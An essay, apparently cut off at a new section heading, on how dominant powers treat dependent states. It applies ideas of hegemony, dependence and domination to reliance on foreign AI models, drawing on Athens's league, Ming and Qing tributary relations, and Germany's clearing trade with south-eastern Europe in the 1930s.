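# How a dominant AI power treats dependent states: hegemony, dependence and restraint

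## What hegemony, dependence and domination mean

Most states and firms that use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rent it from abroad. A hospital in Portugal may write up its scans with a language model that an American company built and runs on its own servers. A bank in Kenya may screen payments with the same model, and a ministry in Chile may use it to draft answers to citizens' letters. None of them has a copy of the model. The American government can order the company to stop serving foreigners, and in effect did so for two models in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes from this episode that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state grants and can take back within days.

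Most of the time the government leaves that power unused. Scholars of politics have long asked why a strong state holds back from weaker ones that need it, and when it stops. They have asked this about Athens and the islands that paid it tribute, imperial China and its neighbours, and the United States and its allies after 1945. The answers depend on a few terms that people often blur in everyday speech. A dominant power is a state or firm that controls something others need and cannot easily replace. A dependent is a state or firm that relies on a dominant power for something whose loss would seriously harm it. A dominant power shows restraint when it does not use an advantage it could use against a dependent.

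### Who makes AI and who can cut it off

The hospital's model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by processing text and images on specialised chips for weeks or months. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, requires tens of thousands of these chips or more. The finished model also uses chips to produce each answer, but this requires far less processing. Compute is the usual word for the processing power used in both.

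The hospital's AI depends on several kinds of firm. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute and TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google buy the chips and install them in data centres, where developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train and run their models. The developers own little of this hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main companies OpenAI rents from, and Amazon and Google as the main ones for Anthropic. A software company then builds the model into a program for radiologists, and the hospital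 may not know whose model the program uses.

These firms can interrupt the supply on different timescales. A developer or a cloud company can close an account within hours, while a chip designer cannot stop a model that is already running and can only refuse the chips Portugal might use to build a replacement. A government can order any firm under its law to do either. These firms occupy what political scientists call chokepoints, points in a network or supply chain from which one actor can cut others off. Woodward and Rogoyski take the idea from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who developed it in 2019 for financial messaging and the internet. Farrell and Newman paired it with a second power, watching the traffic that passes through the hub, so a ministry that sends its citizens' letters to a foreign server can be monitored as well as cut off.

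All this applies to closed models, which stay on servers run by their developer or a cloud company. Some developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A later order to the developer will not affect copies already downloaded.

AI hardware is concentrated in a few countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the two countries' combined share at 90%. The estimates may differ because CNAS counts the compute needed for frontier AI, while Epoch AI counts AI chips in general. Smuggling also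 makes China's share less certain. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

Counting AI compute by location understates the American position, because American companies commonly build data centres abroad. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If one of these companies owns a server in Frankfurt, the server is in Germany but its owner is still subject to the US government's authority.

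These shares don't measure the hold over a single hospital. Running a finished model for a few hundred doctors takes a modest number of chips, which most countries could obtain, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. The ability to make another model as good as the one that was lost is scarce.

### Hegemony, empire and the allies of Athens

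A state that controls a supply can ask for a lot or a little in return. The terms empire and hegemony describe how far its control reaches. In the preface to *Empires* (1986), reprinted on the website Postcolonial Brittany, the political scientist Michael Doyle defines an empire as a relationship in which one state, the metropole, controls both the internal and external policy of another, the periphery. A hegemon controls much or all of other states' external policy but little or none of their internal policy. Doyle adds that the periphery's weakness needs explaining as much as the metropole's strength.

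In Greek, "hegemony" had a friendlier sense. *Hêgemonía*, a study of the word's classical and modern uses, reproduces an older definition of it as the diplomatic and military command that several states granted to one of their number because of its authority, courage and experience of war. States can in principle take back the command they grant, but the history of Athens is the classic example of how they can lose the means to do so.

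After the Greeks repelled the Persian invasion of 480–479 BC, cities around the Aegean asked Athens to lead a league against Persia. Some members supplied warships and crews. Others paid into a common treasury on the island of Delos, where a council of the members met. Thucydides, the Athenian general whose *History of the Peloponnesian War* is the main source, writes in his first book that many members disliked long campaigns away from home and arranged to pay money instead of supplying ships. Athens spent the money on its own fleet. An ally that later wanted to leave had no ships or practised crews, and it faced a navy that its own payments had built. Thucydides blames the allies for ending up in this position.

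Naxos was the first to try to leave the alliance, around 470 BC. Athens besieged the island and forced it back in. Thucydides says Naxos was the first ally to lose its freedom in breach of established custom. A few years later Thasos, which still had a fleet, quarrelled with Athens over a mine and some trading posts on the mainland opposite. Thasos lost a sea battle and looked for another protector. The Spartans secretly promised to invade Athenian territory, but an earthquake and a revolt of their serfs kept them at home. Thasos gave in during the third year of the Athenian siege. It pulled down its walls, handed over its ships, gave up the mine and agreed to pay Athens.

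Modern Diplomacy's *America’s Thucydidean Moment* (2026), a commentary, finds a comparable slide in NATO today. The parallel is loose, since European states still have armies and no American official sits in their courts. The underlying mechanism fits AI more closely. A ministry that rents its model year after year and lets its own programmers go loses the ability to do the work itself, much as Athens's allies lost naval strength by paying money instead of supplying ships.

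By Doyle's test, the league became an empire when Athens began to interfere in the cities' internal affairs. Athens posted garrisons and officials in some of them. Under a surviving decree for Chalcis, cases that could end in exile, death or the loss of citizen rights went to Athens. Doyle contrasts Athens with Sparta in a chapter titled "Athens and Sparta: Empire and Hegemony". Sparta took soldiers from its allies and no tribute, but Thucydides reports that it also took care to have friendly oligarchs govern them. Even the model hegemon therefore interfered somewhat in its allies' internal affairs, and the difference between hegemony and empire is better seen as one of degree.

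The sociologist Richard Lachmann, in *Hegemons, empires, and their elites*, doubts that Athens ruled much directly. He describes an alliance of city-states that paid because Athenian soldiers could arrive by ship, make a terrible example of someone and be home within days or weeks. He argues that hegemony outside the military sphere became possible only with capitalism, which produced elites whose power rests on markets and production and who cannot use force themselves. The people who run a cloud company fit that description. Lachmann's point about the means of control is compatible with Doyle's point about its reach, because the threat of a raid can settle who governs a city as surely as a resident official can.

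Athens' treatment of Melos shows how ruling dependent states can make a power unwilling to tolerate a neutral one. In 416 BC Athens sent an expedition to Melos, a small island of Spartan settlers that had stayed out of the Athenian league. In the debate that Thucydides composed for his fifth book, the Melians offer to remain neutral. The Athenian envoys decline to discuss justice, which they say applies only between equals in power. They argue that the friendship of an independent Melos would harm Athens more than its hatred, because Athens' subjects would take the friendship for weakness. The Melians refused to submit, and Athens besieged the town until it surrendered, then killed the grown men and enslaved the women and children.

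Writers on international relations often treat the Athenian envoys' speech as Thucydides' own view, but many scholars object that he placed it just before his account of Athens' disastrous expedition to Sicily. The envoys' reasoning matters either way, because it explains why a power whose subjects obey out of fear has to keep them afraid and comes to see restraint towards anyone as weakening its control.

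### Dependence before and after adjustment

How much a cut-off would hurt a country depends on whether the country has had time to adjust. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye use "sensitivity" for the harm a change abroad does before a country has altered its policies, and "vulnerability" for the harm that remains after it has done what it can to adjust.

Suppose two countries, A and B, run their tax offices on the same foreign closed model, and the supplier cuts them off. Each loses 20 million euros a month in overtime and late revenue, and each needs three months and 15 million euros to switch to a replacement. A has kept trained staff and a downloaded open-weight model, so its loss falls to 2 million a month after the switch. B goes back to clerks and old software and keeps losing 14 million a month.

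| Imaginary figures, € million | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per month, months 1–3 (sensitivity) | 20 | 20 |
| One-off cost of changing over | 15 | 15 |
| Loss per month from month 4 (vulnerability) | 2 | 14 |
| Total, first year | 93 | 201 |
| Total, second year | 24 | 168 |

A threat to cut the supply for two weeks frightens A and B equally, but a threat to cut it for good should seriously frighten only B. B is therefore more dependent than A, although the first weeks of a stoppage would not show it.

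The supplier's own losses also count. Suppose it earns 3 million a month from each country. A permanent cut then costs the supplier more than it costs A, but far less than it costs B. Comparing losses in money alone makes A's position look stronger than it is, because 3 million matters little to a firm with sales in the billions. Whoever orders the cut also may not bear the supplier's losses. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue from foreign users, which Woodward and Rogoyski see as a commercial reason not to withdraw, but they add that a government order can override it.

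Dominant powers also depend on other states. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, apply Keohane and Nye's work to the AI supply chain: the United States gets critical minerals for chips from overseas partners, China relies on American semiconductor technology, and the European Union relies on American cloud providers. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expect such ties to frustrate leading powers that hope to turn an advantage in AI into geopolitical dominance. That may be too optimistic, because mutual dependence is rarely equal, and the less dependent side can use the imbalance to pressure the other, as Germany did with its trading partners in south-eastern Europe in the 1930s.

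Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply. The estimate is based on input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another. It probably captures sensitivity better than vulnerability, because current purchases are less informative about what either country could arrange in five years.

### The kind master

Suppose B's supplier never cuts the supply or threatens to, and the tax office runs smoothly for twenty years. Is B free of its supplier?

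In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person or state is dominated when another has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. His example, which comes from a long line of republican writers, is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still dominated because the master could withdraw his permission tomorrow, for any reason or none.

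Someone who interferes on terms that the other party controls, alone or jointly, does not interfere "at will" and so does not dominate. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit describes someone who gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and asks to have it back only at a day's notice. When the friend refuses to return the key that evening, he interferes but does not dominate, because he acts on terms that the drinker set and can change. Similarly, a government that loses a case before a court it helped to set up, under rules that bind the other side equally, shares control of the interference. It has no such control if it loses its tax system because an official in another capital signed a letter.

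Unused power also changes behaviour. A slave studies his master's moods and keeps quiet about what might annoy him. A dependent state may drop a planned tax on foreign technology firms, or vote with its supplier at the United Nations, before anyone has asked it to. Because no order was given, a historian who counts only orders will conclude that the relationship is harmonious.

An older view, which runs from Thomas Hobbes to Isaiah Berlin, opposes Pettit's and holds that only interference takes freedom away. Its best recent defenders, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, account for unused power by asking how likely it is to be used. If a master would whip his slave for answering back, the slave cannot both answer back and go unhurt, so he has lost that combination of choices even before any whipping. But a master who would never use his power takes no freedom away. Kramer imagines a gentle giant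 who could subdue the whole neighbourhood but wants only to live alone in a cave. Calling his neighbours unfree seems perverse. It would also imply that every strong state dominates its weak neighbours merely by existing, and we could then no longer use the word "dominates" to distinguish bad neighbours from good ones.

Pettit objects to making freedom depend on how likely interference is. A dependent can make interference less likely by flattering his master, so on this view he could make himself freer by grovelling, which Pettit thinks nobody should accept. Carter and Kramer can answer that the flatterer has given up the option of not flattering, and that counting his options accurately would include that loss. The two sides then agree about nearly every real master. They still disagree about the giant, whose kindness doesn't depend on how anyone behaves. It is fair to doubt that any government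 is like this, if only because elections and coups replace governments.

States do spend money as if unused power mattered. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its satellite navigation system, GPS. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China have since built their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia has restored its older one, GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski hold that the mere possibility of denial drove this spending, even among allies, because no assurance of supply can be fully credible. This does not settle the philosophical dispute, because a planner who weighs a small chance of denial against a ruinous loss would also buy a second system, without thinking about domination. Prestige and industrial policy presumably also played a part.

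What restraint can achieve depends on which view is right. If only interference counts, a dominant power that can be relied on never to cut off its dependents has given them everything they could want from it. If Pettit is right, its restraint makes their lives better but leaves their standing unchanged. Their standing improves only when they gain an exit option (another supplier, or production at home) or when someone besides the dominant power has a say over cut-offs. Pettit's sense of domination is more useful for comparing powers, since it covers what a power could do after a friendly government falls. But actual interference should be recorded separately, because a state whose hospitals have been through ten cut-offs is worse off than one under the same power that has had none.

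### Four questions

A dominant power needs something from its dependents. Athens needed their money for its fleet and, as its envoys at Melos explained, their visible obedience. A developer of AI models needs revenue from abroad. Its government may need something else, such as support against a rival, and the two needs can conflict.

Thasos had one exit option, Sparta, but an earthquake kept it from helping. A second power's promise of supply helps a dependent state only if that power can deliver in the month when the first one stops. Any assessment of a state's exit options therefore has to account for the time and skill needed to change suppliers.

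A treaty, a court, a contract, a legislature at home or the certainty of heavy losses may bind a dominant power. Good intentions do not, because the power can revise them. The Athenian league began with a council in which the members deliberated together. Its treasury moved to Athens in 454 BC, and the council seems to have lapsed.

Latitude is the range of choices a dependent state can make without penalty from the dominant power, and it varies among dependents of the same power. Under Athens, the island of Chios kept its warships and its own government for half a century after Naxos lost its freedom. Then, in the winter of 425 BC, Athens suspected a revolt and told the Chians to pull down a wall they had just built. They asked for the best guarantees they could get that nothing else would change, and pulled it down.

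## Ming and Qing China: a self-sufficient power and its tributaries

Athens depended on its allies' payments and so could not let them leave. China under the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1912) dynasties was far larger than its neighbours and produced most of what it used. Korea, Vietnam and the Ryukyu Islands, a small kingdom between Taiwan and Japan, sent it tribute for centuries and mostly ran their own affairs. One explanation is that a power which needs little from its neighbours has little reason to control them. If so, their autonomy would last only until the power needed something from them. The same could be true of states that depend on an AI leader with no need for foreign customers.

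### How tribute worked

A tributary king sent envoys to the Chinese capital with local products and a letter in which he called himself the emperor's subject. The envoys knelt and touched their foreheads to the ground. In return, the emperor formally confirmed the king in office (investiture) and sent him a seal and the Chinese calendar for dating his documents. According to *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018), investiture recognised the kingdom's sovereignty and named its lawful ruler.

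The Chinese emperor's seal of investiture mattered most to a king with rivals at home. Yi Sŏnggye, a general who seized the Korean throne in 1392, let the Ming emperor choose between two names for his kingdom (the emperor chose Chosŏn) but never obtained investiture, which his son received in 1401. An essay in Fresh Writing, a journal of student work at the University of Notre Dame, reports the political scientist Ji-Young Lee's argument that Chinese recognition strengthened Korean rulers because their subjects respected Chinese culture. Korea's kings thus depended on China partly for their standing with their own people. In Japan, closeness to China won a ruler no such support, and relations were poor.

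Kang and colleagues count 74 Vietnamese missions to the Ming court, one every 3.7 years, and 42 to the Qing between 1644 and 1839. Each involved hundreds of people, who travelled for months and then typically spent half a year in Beijing doing business and gathering news. Chinese emperors often gave gifts worth more than the tribute they received, according to a Hoover Institution essay. Trade was worth even more. The Ming banned private overseas trade until 1567, so tributary status was the main legal way to buy Chinese goods by sea, and the Ryukyus grew rich by reselling silk and porcelain in Japan and South-East Asia.

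Generous gifts can also create dependence. According to the Hoover essay, the Chinese court adviser Lou Jing proposed around 199 BC to supply the Xiongnu, a nomad power then stronger than China, with silk and cloth until they could no longer do without these goods. The Xiongnu ruler submitted in 51 BC, but only after 147 years of intermittent war, so the cloth may have contributed little. Korea and Vietnam were harder to make dependent in this way because they fed and clothed themselves.

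In normal times China made very few demands about how its tributaries governed themselves. It collected no taxes in Korea or Vietnam and stationed no governors there. Vietnam's rulers signed themselves as kings in letters to Beijing and called themselves emperors at home. China also had only loose control over its tributaries' foreign policy, less than Doyle's definition of hegemony implies. In 1471 Vietnam sacked the capital of Champa, its southern neighbor and another Chinese tributary. The Ming court protested but sent no army. Chen (2020), in *The Chinese Tributary System and Traditional International Order in East Asia*, notes that many tributaries set up vassal orders of their own, and the Chams paid tribute to Vietnam well into the eighteenth century.

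The Ryukyus' similar experience shows that a dominant power that wants little from its dependents may also do little to protect them. When the Japanese domain of Satsuma conquered the islands in 1609, the Ming reduced the islands' tribute missions to one every ten years and took no other action. The king went on paying tribute to both China and Satsuma, and his officials hid the Japanese whenever Chinese envoys visited.

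### Counting the wars

The political scientist David Kang set out the case for a peaceful Chinese order in *East Asia Before the West* (2010). In the opening chapter, *The Puzzle*, he finds only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841: China's invasion of Vietnam in 1407 and Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592. Kang argues that the four states shared a Confucian view of the world, in which unequal rank was normal and carried duties on both sides. He gives this, rather than China's self-sufficiency, as the main reason for the peace.

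Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016), in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, supported the claim with a dataset of more than 1,100 entries. The data come mostly from year-by-year chronologies of fighting that Chinese and Korean military historians compiled from court annals. Modern datasets usually define a war as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths, but the annals seldom record deaths. The coders therefore sort each incident by who fought whom and judge from the text whether it was a war, a border skirmish, a pirate raid or an internal revolt. Kang (2014), in *Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?*, breaks down China's external uses of force using an earlier version of the data.

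| China's opponents, number of incidents | Ming, 1368–1644 | Qing, 1644–1841 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steppe and other Central Asian peoples | 192 | 52 | 244 |
| Pirates | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| Korea, Japan and Vietnam | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| All external opponents | 278 | 53 | 331 |

About three-quarters of the incidents involved Central Asian peoples, and only 8% involved the three states. China was not especially peaceful overall. *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State*, a post on the Broadstreet blog, cites the economic historian Philip Hoffman's estimate that early modern China fought interstate wars in 56% of years, compared with 53% for England and 52% for France. This estimate is compatible with Kang's claim about a few neighbours, because it covers China's wars with all states.

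But the choice of neighbours makes the result look stronger than it is. It leaves out Burma, which Qing armies invaded four times between 1765 and 1769. The zero in the Qing column is also hard to accept, since Kang and colleagues class the fighting between Qing troops and Vietnamese rebels in 1788–89 as war. The count of two wars also omits the Manchu invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1636–37, although Kang includes them in his list of the region's major wars and finds 75 incidents from them in the Korean chronology. They were probably left out because the Manchus did not yet rule China. But the Manchus ruled it within a decade, and Korea was still their tributary under the settlement they had imposed.

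Vietnamese annals give a view from the weaker side. Kang and colleagues found 279 incidents of violence in them between 1365 and 1789, of which 189 were revolts or fights over the throne. Interstate war took up 27 years according to the article's text and 39 according to its table, less than a tenth of the period either way, and most of the entries come from the Ming occupation. The annals record few preparations against China. But court scholars compiled them between 1859 and 1884 for an emperor devoted to Confucian learning, and they may make the court look more reverent towards China than it was.

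This evidence does not show that shared norms kept the peace. Kang and colleagues concede that they cannot test whether hierarchy caused the peace, because China and Vietnam had the same unequal relationship throughout the period, which leaves nothing to compare it with. *The Rise and Fall of the Confucian Long Peace* (Gigante, Stone and colleagues, 2025) introduces a separate dataset for 1598–1894 and describes relations among the four states as often tenuous, based more on shared interests than on a communal spirit.

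The historian Peter Perdue (2015) objects to the idea of a single order in *The Tenacious Tributary System*. He argues that no Chinese dynasty had a term for a "tributary system", and historians deny that one existed. Perdue thinks the phrase survives because it lets pundits contrast a timeless Chinese way of conducting foreign relations with a Western one. Fairbank and Têng (1941) gave the concept its classic form in *On The Ch'ing Tributary System*. Smith (2013) accepts in *Mapping China and the Question of a China-Centered Tributary System* that scholars had good reason to question it, but regrets that they now ignore much of Fairbank's valuable research.

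Perdue seems to be right that Qing relations with other peoples varied. The Qing signed a treaty with Russia in 1689 much as equals would, and they governed Mongolia through a separate office with its own rules. Korea was the most compliant tributary, so it doesn't represent the others. The variety is useful because it lets us ask why Koreans had more latitude than Mongols.

### Why China left its neighbours alone

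Taking over a neighbour is worthwhile for a ruler only if the yearly gain from control exceeds the yearly cost of garrisons, officials and revolts. A self-sufficient power has little to gain, while a hostile population and long supply lines raise the cost. Shared norms can restrain a ruler even when the gain exceeds the cost, because he thinks it wrong to attack an obedient vassal. They can also reduce the gain, because a neighbour that already defers has less left to give.

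The founder of the Ming dynasty told his descendants not to invade Vietnam, Korea, Japan and twelve other countries. He wrote that these places lay behind mountains and seas, that their land could not supply China, and that their people could not be made to obey. He feared that a later emperor would rely on China's wealth and attack them for glory. He argued from China's needs and the burdens of conquest, and said little about the duties of a Confucian superior.

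Brantly Womack's *China and Vietnam* (2006) explains how such a relationship can last. China could survive losing a war in Vietnam, but Vietnam could lose everything, so it watches China more closely and resists harder than its size suggests. China therefore cannot get its way by force without losses it would find unacceptable. Vietnam defers to China, which assures China that Vietnam will not challenge its position, and China recognises Vietnam's autonomy, which makes it safe for Vietnam to defer. If China ignores that autonomy, deference begins to look like surrender and Vietnam has reason to arm. In Womack's account, these norms matter, but they depend on how much China would lose by trying to conquer Vietnam.

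Yuan-kang Wang is more sceptical. In *Harmony and War* (2011) he finds that Song and Ming courts attacked when they were strong and turned to defence when they were weak, whatever Confucian texts recommended. Fresh Writing summarises a related article in which he applies this to the voyages of the admiral Zheng He, who from 1405 toured South-East Asia and the Indian Ocean with some 27,000 soldiers and invited rulers to send tribute. Zheng He used force three times, including in 1415, when he crushed a rising against a king in Sumatra whom China supported. Other rulers could see what refusal might bring, and a count of battles leaves out threats that succeeded without fighting.

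Wang's theory is less able to explain the long periods when China was strong and Korea was within reach. He can answer that Korea's submission gave the Ming what they wanted without the use of force. That is reasonable, but it implies that the Ming did not want very much.

**Vietnam.** In 1400 a minister, Hồ Quý Ly, deposed the Trần dynasty, which held Chinese investiture. A Trần claimant asked the Ming for help, and they sent him home with an escort, but Vietnamese troops ambushed the party just over the border. The Yongle emperor then invaded with a force that Kang and colleagues put at 215,000, and by 1407 he had made Vietnam a Chinese province, against his father's instruction. He declared that he did not covet its land or wealth but could not let rebels go unpunished. Fresh Writing takes this declaration as evidence of his moral outlook, although a conqueror would have said much the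 same. Norms did have some influence here, but they gave the emperor a reason to invade, because he saw himself as the guardian of the rules the usurper had broken and felt bound to act.

The Ming occupation ended because it cost too much. Lê Lợi, a landowner from the south of the country, fought the Ming for ten years, and the emperors after Yongle came to see the province as a distraction. In 1427 he defeated an army of 100,000, then immediately offered tribute. The Ming recognised him as king in 1431. Kang and colleagues call the episode an anomaly, but it was the only time the Ming tried direct rule, and they gave up after twenty years. From then on, Vietnam's autonomy depended partly on its proven ability to make occupation expensive, and not only on the dominant power's good will.

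Two later episodes support the same conclusion. In 1540 the Ming massed another 100,000 men on the border against Mạc Đăng Dung, who had taken the throne. He crossed bareheaded with forty officials to submit, gave up a little territory and accepted a lower rank, and the army went home. In 1788 the Qing sent troops to restore the Lê dynasty at its request. The rebel leader Nguyễn Huệ drove them out, apologised and offered tribute, and the Qing invested him as king instead. If the duty to protect a lawful dynasty had governed Qing policy, they would have tried again. They dropped the Lê once restoring the dynasty became harder and the winner was willing to defer.

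The Ming and Qing showed much less restraint on the steppe, which Kang attributes to the nomads not sharing the Confucian outlook. But the Qing had much in common with the Mongols. Qing rulers married their daughters to Mongol princes and supported the same Tibetan Buddhism, but they still fixed each group's pastures and punished people who crossed the boundaries. They never interfered this much in Korea after 1644. Nor did the ruinous expense of supplying an army across Central Asia stop them from fighting the Zunghars, a western Mongol people, on and off from 1690 to 1757. They destroyed the Zunghar state and very nearly wiped out the Zunghars as a people.

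The difference was that horsemen from the steppe could threaten Beijing, as a Mongol army did in 1550 after the Ming had refused to let Mongols trade for cloth, grain and iron. Kang quotes Perdue as writing that the threat from the north-west was in every ruler's mind. China needed few goods from the steppe apart from horses, but it badly needed security there. Self-sufficiency in goods therefore does not by itself produce restraint.

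China demanded very different things of Korea as its own needs changed. In the first decades of the dynasty, while the Ming were fighting the Mongols, they made Korea supply tens of thousands of horses. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592 on its way to China, the Ming sent an army to defend the kingdom and then negotiated with the Japanese despite Korean objections. Once the Japanese had left, the Chinese troops went home and Korea regained its former latitude.

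The Manchus demanded less of Korea after they took Beijing. In 1627 they were a regional power north-east of China, short of grain and at war with the Ming, whom Korea supported. They invaded Korea that year and again in the winter of 1636, when it refused to recognise their ruler as emperor. The Korean king surrendered early in 1637 and had to break with the Ming, send his sons as hostages, deliver rice, and provide soldiers and ships for the war. The Manchus took Beijing in 1644, released the princes soon afterwards and reduced the tribute in stages. Korea had not become harder to coerce, and many Koreans still despised the Manchus as barbarians, so neither the difficulty of coercion nor shared norms can easily explain the relief. The Manchus probably needed less from Korea because they now had the whole of China to draw on and no Ming army to fight.

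In the 1860s and early 1870s, Qing officials told French and American diplomats who complained about Korea that it was a tributary but governed itself. Japan forced Korea to open its ports in 1876, when Russia was already on Korea's border. In July 1882 unpaid soldiers in Seoul mutinied and attacked the Japanese legation. The Qing sent about 3,000 troops, seized the king's father, who had taken power, and held him in China for three years. A trade agreement that autumn gave Chinese merchants privileges in Korea and stated that these followed from Korea's tributary status. From 1885 Yuan Shikai, the Qing representative in Seoul, interfered in Korean appointments and loans and tried to stop Korea from opening a legation in Washington.

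Steamships and the telegraph had made intervention easier by then, and Chinese officials had learned from European empires how to run a dependency, so rivalry was not the only thing that had changed. But the rituals of tribute continued throughout, and they did not protect the Koreans. In the Korean episodes, China allowed Korea less freedom whenever it saw the peninsula as a route for an enemy. Vietnam faced no such enemy until the French arrived, and it kept its freedom mainly because China had failed to conquer it. Shared norms made deference easy to offer and accept, and they may have prevented quarrels that no chronology records, but no emperor in these cases clearly gave up something he badly wanted because of them.

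In 1894 the Korean king asked China for troops to help suppress a peasant rebellion, and Japan sent its own army. Japan won the war that followed, and in the treaty of 1895 China recognised Korea's full independence and the end of Korean tribute. Japan made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910.

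## Germany and south-eastern Europe in the 1930s: trade turned into leverage

Unlike Qing China, which could manage without anything Korea or Vietnam sent it, Germany in the 1930s needed imported food and raw materials. After its banking crisis of 1931, it had very little gold or foreign currency to pay for them. It turned to the farming countries of south-eastern Europe, which were also short of currency and would accept payment in another form. By 1938 Bulgaria was selling more than half of its exports to Germany, which on paper paid very good prices.

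### Payment without foreign currency

A Dresden cigarette maker buying Bulgarian tobacco in 1936 would pay marks into an account at a clearing office in Berlin, where they stayed, and the Bulgarian National Bank would pay the tobacco merchant in leva, the Bulgarian currency. When a Bulgarian cooperative ordered a German pump, it would pay leva to the National Bank, and the Berlin office would pay the pump's maker out of the cigarette maker's marks. Asenova (2007), in a thesis on German-Bulgarian trade, describes this system, known as clearing, as international payment through blocked accounts.

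Germany often bought more from its trading partners than it sold to them, so they built up balances of marks in Berlin that they could spend only on German goods. In effect they were lending to Germany, and the larger their balances grew, the more reason they had to order from German factories.

German buyers often paid well above the world price. The gain was smaller than it looked because German goods were also expensive at the official exchange rate. If Bulgaria received 130 marks for tobacco worth 100 elsewhere, it gained nothing when a pump cost 130 marks in Germany and the equivalent of 100 in England. But growers had few other buyers. Britain favoured its empire's farm goods after 1932, and British smokers preferred Virginia tobacco. From the mid-1930s the German chemical firm IG Farben also contracted with Romanian and Bulgarian farmers to grow soya beans for the German market, which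 tied more land to a single customer.

### Why good terms can give power

Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Berlin, explained how ordinary trade could become political power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He distinguished a supply effect from an influence effect. The supply effect is the strength a state gains from the goods it imports, such as oil for its army. A government that wants this effect buys what it would need in a war, builds up stocks and prefers suppliers whose deliveries an enemy's navy cannot stop. The influence effect is the power a state gains from being able to stop the trade, since a partner that would suffer from a stoppage has a reason to please that state.

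In Hirschman's account, the influence effect depends on how much the partner gains by trading. Suppose Bulgaria sells its tobacco crop to Germany for 100 million leva a year and could get 70 million elsewhere. Losing the German market would cost it 30 million. If Germany pays 130 million instead, the loss doubles to 60 million. Paying Bulgaria more therefore increases the harm Germany could do by ending the trade.

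The influence also depends on how long and painful it would be to adjust to a stoppage, which is close to what Keohane and Nye later called vulnerability. It depends too on who would bear the loss. Without being asked, tobacco merchants and growers who sell only to Germany will press their own government to stay on good terms with it.

Hirschman's figures for Bulgaria in 1938 show how unequal the relationship was.

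| Trade in 1938 | Share of Bulgaria's trade | Share of Germany's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian goods sold to Germany | 59% of exports | 1.5% of imports |
| German goods sold to Bulgaria | 52% of imports | 1.1% of exports |

Bulgaria sent nearly three-fifths of its exports, including tobacco, to Germany. That share was about 39 times as large as the share of Germany's imports that came from Bulgaria. If trade had stopped, Bulgaria would have needed new buyers for all these goods, while Germany could have replaced them fairly easily. The export share exaggerates the harm this would have done to Bulgaria as a whole, because most Bulgarians were peasants who ate much of what they grew, but it probably doesn't exaggerate the harm to the tobacco districts.

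A large state that wants influence therefore has a reason to trade with small ones. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, summarises Hirschman's idea as a large state steering commerce towards smaller partners and then exploiting their dependence. That describes a deliberate policy, but Hirschman wrote that such power could arise without one. He wrote that Germany turned to the south-east because currencies on both sides were weak, and that the turn began before Hitler took office. Germany already scored 158 in 1925 on his index of how far a country's exports leaned towards small trading partners, compared with 114 for Britain and 93 for France.

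In a separate paper, Asenova treats clearing as a form of restraint in which the hegemon gave small states economic benefits and gained authority over them in return. This fits Hirschman's account, because Germany held back from pressing Bulgaria for lower prices, which made losing Germany as a customer more frightening.

### What Germany got for its money

The political results were mixed. Bulgaria joined Germany's alliance on 1 March 1941, but by then a German army was waiting across the Danube in Romania, and Germany had helped Bulgaria recover territory from Romania the year before. Turkey sent more than 40% of its exports to Germany in 1938 but still signed a mutual assistance treaty with Britain and France in October 1939. Greece sold over a third of its exports to Germany but accepted a British guarantee. Yugoslavia's government joined the German alliance on 25 March 1941, and Yugoslav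 officers overthrew it two days later. Germany invaded Yugoslavia and Greece in April.

If dependence on German trade had determined major decisions such as alliances, Turkey and Greece should have been more obedient than they were. Trade may still have won Germany smaller favours that a list of alliances would not show, such as deliveries of ore or less criticism in the press.

The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl doubts that Germany gained much even financially. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used archival records of Germany's foreign exchange balances for 1938–40 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. He attributes the region's earlier dependence on Germany partly to the collapse of its trade with the Soviet Union, and his adjusted figures show a regional pattern similar to that of 1913. Exploitation generally began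 with military occupation, and was then massive. These findings weaken the view that clearing was disguised plunder more than they weaken the case for the influence effect, which requires the partner to gain from the trade.

### Wagner's objection

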